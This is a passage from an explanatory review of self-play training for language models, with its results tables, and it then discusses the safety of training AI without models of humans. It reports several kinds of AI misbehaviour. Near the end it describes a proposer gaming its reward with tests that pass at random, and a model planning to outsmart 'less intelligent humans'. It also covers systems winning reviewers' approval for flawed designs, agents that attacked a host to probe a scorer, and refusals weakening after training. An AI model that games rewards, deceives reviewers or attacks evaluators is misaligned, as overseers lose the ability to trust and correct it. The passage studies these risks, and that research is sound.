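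| Self-Challenging Agents | 66.4 | 35.7 | 51.9 |
| Explorer-Zero | 85.1 | 42.9 | 59.7 |
| Human-written tasks | 95.7 | 49.6 | 62.7 |
| Explorer-Zero, then human-written tasks | 98.6 | 63.3 | 69.2 |

Explorer-Zero outperformed both of the other self-play methods in every comparison. In AppWorld, it came within 3 points of a model trained on human-written tasks, data that AppWorld's creators had spent five months producing. Combining the two approaches gave the best results, but some of that advantage may reflect longer training, because the combined run had 200 steps of self-play before its 150 steps on human-written tasks.

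The researchers also compared three versions of the proposer. These ALFWorld scores come from rooms like those in training.

| Version | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes tasks in one go, without exploring | 59.3 | 4.8 | 29.5 |
| Explores and performs the task, no subtasks | 65.7 | 24.7 | 45.8 |
| Full Explorer-Zero | 84.3 | 42.9 | 59.7 |

In ScienceWorld, writing tasks in one go left the model worse than it was before training. The drop could come from the lack of exploration or from a change in the check. The proposer takes no actions in this version, so there is no saved final state, and the system instead uses the most common final state among the solver's attempts.

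The adapted R-Zero helps separate the effect of exploring from that of saving the final state, because its proposer explores but its answers still come from agreement among attempts. In ScienceWorld and AppWorld it scored 24.8 and 47.3, about the same as the version that does both. Exploration therefore seems to account for the improvement there, and saving the final state added nothing by itself. In ALFWorld, however, R-Zero scored only 24.3, far below even the version that doesn't explore. The two scores come from different sets of rooms, but the full system did about equally well in both, so the choice of rooms probably doesn't explain the gap.

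Adding subtasks improved results in all three environments, by 14 to 19 points. In AppWorld, the gain was mostly on the most complicated tasks, where partial credit should matter most. The full system changes both the tasks and the rewards, so the comparison can't show whether the gains came from better tasks or better rewards.

### Questions whose answers come from text

Simulated apps contain only what their designers put into them. Wei and colleagues criticize AZR on similar grounds, arguing that a person who could interact only with a Python interpreter might master Python but would never learn what real software projects contain. Documents offer far more material. In SPICE, a 2025 system, a model generates its practice from a collection of documents. Wei and colleagues report that SPICE outperformed self-play without documents on general reasoning. In *Search Self-Play* (2026), by Lu,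 Wen and colleagues, the material comes from searches, and the answers come from the retrieved evidence.

This removes the need for the proposer to supply the answer from its own knowledge, much as the executor does for AZR. But a document can contain factual errors, whereas running a Python program gives its correct output by definition. Suppose a page gives 1932 as the year a bridge opened, when the correct year is 1934. If the proposer generates a question about the year, the stored answer will be 1932, and a solver that answers 1934 will receive no reward, even though the comparison of the two numbers is exact. A page can also be accurate but describe a different bridge with the same name.

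Such errors may matter little if most of the text is accurate, because training tolerates a fair amount of random noise. They would be more serious if the proposer learned to select dubious passages, on which the solver fails more often. Chu and colleagues also caution that a system of this kind remains tied to its original texts and may reinforce its existing biases.

### Tasks with no agreed answer

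A poem or a piece of personal advice has no reference answer to check it against. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) survey the field and argue that the lack of such an answer affects the choice of tasks as much as the grading. Every proposer reward described so far depends on how often the solver succeeds. Without a definition of success, the proposer can't tell an easy writing task from a hard one, so its tasks may swing between trivial and impossible.

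Variety is also hard to maintain. Without outside examples, a proposer tends to write the kinds of task its training made most likely and to neglect rare ones, such as those that depend on a subtle metaphor. Yu and colleagues tested this by generating 1,000 requests under each of several conditions and estimating how many distinct kinds each set contained. By this measure, the most varied model produced the equivalent of 12 kinds without examples. The figure was 29.1 when the prompts drew on a whole collection of 175 example tasks.

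Grading by a language model brings back the problems of learned verifiers. Yu and colleagues collected 150 cases to test whether length, formatting or a confident tone would mislead a judge. Nine models chose the better of two responses in 36% to 54% of cases on average, no better than guessing. With a written list of criteria, they did so in 64% to 84% of cases, but somebody has to write the criteria, and even the best judge was still wrong in about one case in six.

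### Training the judge as well

Chu and colleagues replaced the rule-based verifier with a learned judge and trained it alongside the proposer and solver. The judge gives every response a score from 0 to 1, which is the solver's reward. The proposer's reward is higher when the solver's average score is low, minus a penalty for repetition. The system then keeps the tasks on which the solver's scores vary most. The average score gives the proposer a measure of difficulty, though a low score could mean that the task is hard, the task is badly written, or the judge is mistaken.

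A fixed judge can only reward differences in quality that it recognises. But if the judge learned from its own scores, it would reinforce its own mistakes. Chu and colleagues therefore train it on pairs of responses whose order depends on how the models produced them:

- The solver's answer should beat the proposer's answer to the same task, because only the solver trains to answer well.
- An answer assembled from subquestions should beat the solver's direct answer. This idea comes from iterated amplification.

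If $y^+$ is the supposedly better response to task $x$ and $y^-$ the worse one, training reduces

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(J(x, y^+) - J(x, y^-)\big)$$

where $J$ is the judge's raw score and $\sigma$ converts the difference into a probability. If the better response scores 2 and the worse one 1, the judge gives a 73% probability to the right order and the loss is 0.31.

To test the assumed orders, the researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 which response in each pair was better. For the first kind of pair, it chose the solver's answer 87.9% of the time at the start and about 66% later. For the second kind, it chose the assembled answer only 21.1% of the time in the first round, but more than 50% in the fourth and 70–80% later. So when the solver was weak, splitting up a task usually made the answer worse, and the judge was trained on labels that were mostly backwards for these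 pairs. This is a warning for iterated amplification, which relies on the combined answer being better from the first round on.

The results for the 4-billion-parameter model were nevertheless good:

| Version | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| Fixed judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| Judge trained in the loop | 54.4 | 20.8 |

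For the first three rounds, the model improved about as much with the fixed judge as with the trained one. It then levelled off with the fixed judge, but with the trained judge it was still improving after ten rounds. The fixed judge was still enough for most of the gain, providing 7.8 of the 9.5 points on checkable tasks and 6.8 of the 11.2 on open-ended ones. It was an existing reward model, built from preferences that people and AI systems had curated together. "Zero data" in the paper's title therefore means no new data, and the judge already reflects a good deal of human judgment.

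The open-ended scores also warrant some caution because other language models assign them. About two thirds of the gain comes from one benchmark, AlpacaEval, where the score rose from 6.2 to 28.6. If its grader favors the same kinds of answers as the training judge, some of the improvement may be in style. Having people compare the answers would be a better test.

### How far self-play could go

David Silver, the first author of the AlphaGo Zero paper, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wrote *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). Yu and colleagues summarise it as a call for systems that depend less on fixed collections of human-labelled data and more on what they generate and explore for themselves. The results on software partly support this approach, since the model learned more from bugs it made itself than from human-written tasks. Explorer-Zero's results support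 it less clearly, because the model still learned more from human-written tasks, which remained useful after self-play. In both cases, the feedback came from an environment that people had built and a program could reset.

The strongest doubts come from Wei and colleagues themselves, who argue in an appendix that self-play between a proposer and a solver can fail in ways that self-play in Go can't. A Go player is rewarded only for winning, but a proposer is rewarded for finding tasks that the solver completes at a particular rate, and a clever enough proposer could achieve that rate without teaching the solver anything.

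The proposer's simplest trick is to write a test that passes at random 20% of the time, which earns it close to its best reward whatever the solver does. Running the test twice would often expose this. But the proposer could compute the result from the text of the solver's code, so that the same repair always gets the same result but different repairs still pass or fail by luck. If the proposer can't change the tests, it could hide a similar trick in the program and make the code too tangled for the solver to understand.

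Another strategy, which needs no trick, is to set only one kind of task. If the solver finds long multiplication hard, the proposer can keep lengthening the numbers as the solver improves. Each task is valid and suitably difficult, but the solver learns only multiplication. Wei and colleagues call such a proposer a tunnel-vision challenger. They don't report seeing any of these strategies in training, and a model may need to understand its own situation to invent the more devious ones. Tunnel vision is more plausible in the near term, since R-Zero's questions already repeat the same few problems in different words.

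Their last argument is that two copies of a model could communicate more efficiently in a private code than in English, so prolonged self-play may make a model worse at talking to people. It may also learn strategies that suit only a partner like itself. For example, in the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A purely self-interested player should accept any positive offer, but people often reject offers they find unfair.

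Wei and colleagues therefore recommend less self-play than a Go program uses. They would keep the proposer close to its original instructions, draw its tasks from large and varied collections of real code or documents, and use self-play to improve a model's English only if the model also continues to see how people write.

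## Whether rule-based training keeps models of humans out

Wei and colleagues want models in self-play to keep seeing how people write, but other researchers have argued for AI systems that know as little about people as possible. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant, who worked at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, urge safety researchers to put more effort into systems without human models. They use "human model" to mean any learned model of what people want, approve of or do, such as a network that predicts whether a person will approve of a described outcome. Rule-based self-play looks like a natural way to avoid human models, since no person's opinion enters the reward.

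### Why approval becomes weaker evidence

Kumar and Garrabrant's main concern is auditing. They imagine an advanced AI system that designs a city's transit network. People first test it on invented cities, and it produces sensible-looking designs with supporting arguments. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that whether this is enough to trust it with a real city depends on whether the system models people. People want a good design, but they can only check whether a design looks good to them. A system that has a lot of information about transit but little about people can produce a convincing design mainly by producing a good one. If it also has information about what convinces people, it can get approval for a bad design.

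As a hypothetical example of how much this could matter, suppose that half of each system's designs are good and that reviewers approve 95% of the good ones. Suppose they also approve 10% of the bad designs from a system without a model of what impresses them, and 80% from a system with one.

| | Without a human model | With a human model |
|---|---|---|
| Designs that reviewers approve | 52.5% | 87.5% |
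| Approved designs that are good | 90% | 54% |

The second system gets approval far more often, but its approved designs are good only slightly more than half the time. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to studying past tests instead of the material, which makes a high mark weaker evidence of knowledge.

Avoiding human models doesn't completely remove the problem. If people reject flawed designs and keep adjusting the system until its designs pass, they may end up with a system whose flaws they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this selection pressure to be weaker than optimising for approval within the system, because it acts much less often.

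Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about bugs. If a programmer accidentally reverses the sign of an objective, a system that solves abstract puzzles will do something useless, but one with an accurate model of human preferences might pursue the opposite of what people want. Such a model would also help a faulty system predict which mistakes its overseers will make and which loopholes they will miss. Kumar and Garrabrant think the designs for modelling humans and manipulating them are very similar, so a small error could turn one into the other. Outsiders could also try to control even a system with the right values by threatening what it cares about.

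A more speculative concern is that a detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer. Another is that a system that predicts goal-directed people might develop parts with goals of their own, though Kumar and Garrabrant think human modelling increases this risk only slightly.

### Kumar and Garrabrant's reservations

They don't claim these arguments are decisive, and they spend much of the post on the difficulties. The most serious difficulty is that it isn't obvious how to put a system without human models to good use. Even if it could prove any theorem or manufacture objects atom by atom, people would still have to turn what they want into precise tasks, without help from a system that understands them. Explicit objectives tend to leave out things people care about, which is one reason researchers turned to human feedback.

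Rule-based training may also be unable to exclude information about people. Designing a transit system requires knowing what its passengers need, and even an abstract puzzle reveals something about whoever designed it. Modelling people may give the best performance on some tasks.

Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that developers should decide early whether human modelling is a good idea, and then either do it very well or avoid it altogether.

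### STEM AI

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) considers a similar proposal called STEM AI. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use tools for inspecting the network to make sure that it isn't modelling anything else. Without complex models of human behaviour, it should be much less able to trick people.

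Hubinger doesn't expect the choice of problems to make the system safe by itself. He thinks the best possible solvers of technical problems would probably adopt aims that conflict with people's interests, such as acquiring resources, which help with almost any goal. Safety would therefore depend on the inspection tools, and he hopes that leaving people out of the problems would make the model easier to inspect. A model that considers only technical problems could still build another model that considers other things. To prevent this, he suggests either ruling out any internal search for ways to reach a goal, or ensuring that the search is myopic, meaning that it concerns only the present answer and not later consequences.

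He was also unsure whether STEM AI could compete. In 2020 it was unclear whether machine learning would advance as well on hard technical problems as on language. Among the theorem provers described earlier, MINIMO, which learned without human text, reached only elementary results, while STP and SGS, which built on pretrained language models, proved much harder theorems. MINIMO was also a much smaller project, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that leaving out human text makes a prover much weaker.

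A successful STEM AI could still help with problems such as protein folding and curing major illnesses, and Hubinger thinks its economic benefits could exceed those of any other kind of advanced AI. But it couldn't help to align other systems, because that requires thinking about people. It might also produce technology that makes powerful AI easier to build without making it safer. Developers could direct it towards work that might help with alignment, such as whole-brain emulation (simulating a person's brain on a computer), but Hubinger doubts that this would be possible or help much.

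### Go without people

AlphaGo Zero avoids human models about as completely as any system could, because neither its data nor its reward described people. Yet its network predicted almost half of the moves in professional games. This is a problem for Kumar and Garrabrant's way of stating the case against human models, which describes the danger in terms of mutual information, or how much one thing reveals about another. AlphaGo Zero's outputs reveal a lot about professionals' moves, but only because both depend on what works in Go. The network that DeepMind trained on human games predicted those moves about five percentage points better. The difference probably reflects habits peculiar to people, which is closer to what a useful test should measure.

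AlphaGo Zero did learn to predict one player, itself. Such a model can help an opponent. In Wang and colleagues' attack on KataGo, the attacker used KataGo's own network to predict its replies. This fits the claim that a system can more easily exploit someone it can predict, but people, unlike KataGo, notice when they keep losing in the same way.

AlphaGo Zero learned nothing about people because it started from random parameters and nothing in its domain exposed it to them. The exact scoring of Go doesn't explain this, since AlphaGo Master learned from the same kind of score but started from human games. Two systems with the same reward can therefore differ in how much they learn about people.

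### Human knowledge in the Absolute Zero Reasoner

Zhao and colleagues compare their approach to AlphaZero, which they also describe as needing no human supervision. The comparison is fair for the rewards, and people didn't write AZR's training tasks either. But AZR starts from a language model trained on human text, so in this respect it is more like AlphaGo Master. Kumar and Garrabrant had anticipated this difference, writing that an AI trained in a procedurally generated virtual world (one created by a program following rules) seems much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. AZR combines the two kinds of training.

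AZR's outputs clearly show human knowledge. One of its puzzles uses Heron's formula to calculate a triangle's area, which the model must have learned from people's writing. In a printed solution to an English task, the reasoning switches to Chinese mid-sentence. Training against the executor did not introduce the formula or the Chinese, and it gave the model no incentive to drop them.

AZR's prompts also introduce the idea of a person by telling the proposer that a "test subject" will take its IQ test. The test subject is the same language model in the solver role, but this wording encourages the proposer to imagine a reader and judge what that reader will find hard.

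The learnability reward is higher when the proposer correctly judges the solver's limits, so a reward with no human judgment in it can still train a model to predict another reasoner. In AZR, the solver learned to reason largely from human text, so some of what confuses it might also confuse people. This is speculation, and most of what the proposer learns could be specific to tracing Python.

AZR follows neither of Kumar and Garrabrant's recommendations. It contains a model of humans from pretraining, and self-play neither removes that model nor checks whether it is good.

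### The "uh-oh moment"

Zhao and colleagues also trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with the same rewards. At step 132, its reasoning about what task to propose included a plan to design a "ludicrous and convoluted" Python function whose output would be extremely hard to work out. The stated aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues called this the "uh-oh moment" and presented it as a safety warning.

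The model had been prompted to write a program whose output would be hard for a test subject to predict, which explains much of the passage. The remark about machines and less intelligent humans goes beyond the prompt. It resembles a common theme in stories about AI, so it probably came from pretraining. The model couldn't have learned it from an executor that runs programs and compares outputs.

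Zhao and colleagues write that the Llama model produced such reasoning "occasionally" and that they saw "several instances", but they print only one and give no rate. By step 132, the model would have written about 50,000 proposals and graded answers, so such reasoning could be extremely rare. They also don't compare the trained model with the original Llama under the same prompt. A simple way to test whether training made a difference would be to give the original the prompt 50,000 times and count similar remarks.

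One example shows that training on the executor's verdicts doesn't guarantee reasoning free of hostile remarks about people, which isn't surprising because the executor never graded the reasoning. The example can't show that self-play caused the remark, that the model had a lasting aim, or that it would have acted on one. The model was only about to write a puzzle. Zhao and colleagues report no such passages from their Qwen models, which had the same rewards, so the starting model may matter more than the reward. But they don't describe a systematic search for such passages in either family.

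"Absolute Zero" suggests verifiable rewards as an alternative to supervision by a teacher weaker than the learner, but says the approach still needs oversight. It lists as a limitation that it doesn't address how to manage such a system safely.

### Does an automatic scorer teach a system to model the scorer?

A policy can exploit a scorer without knowing anything about how it works, by repeating whatever has earned a reward. Knowing about the scorer becomes more useful when a system can investigate it, and especially when the system can't do the task as intended.

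METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, seemed to do so mainly to learn how an automatic scorer worked. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, didn't investigate earlier incidents in training, so its finding doesn't establish self-play as a cause.

How much a system learns about people by modelling a scorer depends on the scorer. To predict whether an executor will accept a sorting program written in Python, the system has to understand Python. Software tests cover the cases that a programmer thought of, so a system that can predict which cases are missing knows something about programmers. A learned judge imitates human preferences, so a system that models it well also models what people like.

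### One incentive fewer

Even if AZR has learned a lot about people, its narrow reward does less to train it to use that knowledge on its overseers. A policy trained against a judge can get a higher reward by finding words that the judge likes. A code executor doesn't reward flattery or a confident tone, so training on its results doesn't directly turn knowledge of people into skill at pleasing them.

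This reply fits Kumar and Garrabrant's own argument. People still influenced AZR by choosing which of a small number of versions to keep, but the executor affected hundreds of rewards at each of 500 steps. In iterated amplification, human judgment influences the training answers much more directly. If pressure within training is the more dangerous kind, replacing the judge with an executor is an improvement.

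The benefit lasts only while the reward stays narrow. If a developer later trains the same model on users' ratings, the incentive to please people returns, and self-play may have made the model better at working out what earns a high rating. Rule-based training also gives the model no incentive to protect people. The executor gives no reward for refusing a harmful request, so the model could lose whatever tendency it had to refuse.

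### Separating pretraining from the reward

To find out how much each contributes, researchers would have to vary the starting model and the reward separately:

| Starting model | Reward from a fixed program | Reward from human approval |
|---|---|---|
| No human text | Run 1 | Run 2 |
| Human text | Run 3, similar to AZR | Run 4 |

All four runs would need the same network design, tasks and amount of training. Researchers would then test how well each model predicted people's judgments and how often it misled reviewers about the quality of its work. Comparing the rows would show the effect of pretraining, and comparing the columns would show the effect of the reward. A further run with random rewards would help show which effects come from extra training regardless of the reward.

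The models not trained on human text would need some other preparation before self-play, such as pretraining on program-generated examples. The tasks could use a small artificial language like the one Pu and colleagues designed. People would also have to be able to judge the answers without running the checker, or their rewards would be nearly identical to the checker's.

No published experiment appears to have made this full comparison. The closest evidence comes from *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), which tested AZR models built on Qwen's general and Coder models, with 7B and 14B parameters. After self-play, all of the models gave fewer safe responses on benchmarks of harmful requests, and the Coder models refused fewer requests for risky code. The researchers also repeated the training on both 7B models for 200 steps, testing them every 10 steps, and found that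 safety declined gradually.

Each comparison keeps the pretraining fixed, so the change must have come from the later training. The cause could be the executor's rewards, the proposed tasks, or a lot of practice at answering whatever the prompt asks. A less worrying possibility is that the models only look less safe because they got better at answering. They were base models, before instruction tuning, and such models sometimes fail to produce a usable answer to a request, harmful or not. If the benchmarks count a muddled answer to a harmful request as safe, a model's safety score will fall as its answers improve.

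In another experiment, Shao, Ren and colleagues found that refusals can fall without any training on rewards. They let a coding agent, built on a 480-billion-parameter Qwen model, collect strategies from its earlier work and read them before new tasks, without changing its parameters. The share of requests for risky code that it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. A focus on completing tasks may therefore be enough to weaken refusals, whatever the reward.

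By contrast, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) report in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* that RLVR can improve reasoning while maintaining or improving safety on five benchmarks designed to provoke harmful answers. They also derive limits on how far safety can fall if training includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. AZR omits this kind of penalty, which might explain why its safety scores fell.

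A standard inequality shows why such a penalty could help. If $D$ measures how far a model's distribution of answers to a prompt has moved from the original (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), then the probability $p$ of an unsafe answer to that prompt can change by at most

$$|p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}| \le \sqrt{D/2}$$

If $D = 0.02$ on a prompt, an unsafe answer to that prompt can become at most 10 percentage points more likely. This limit doesn't carry over to other prompts. A model that has hardly changed on maths questions could have changed much more on requests for help with a crime, so the penalty protects reliably only if training also covers such requests.
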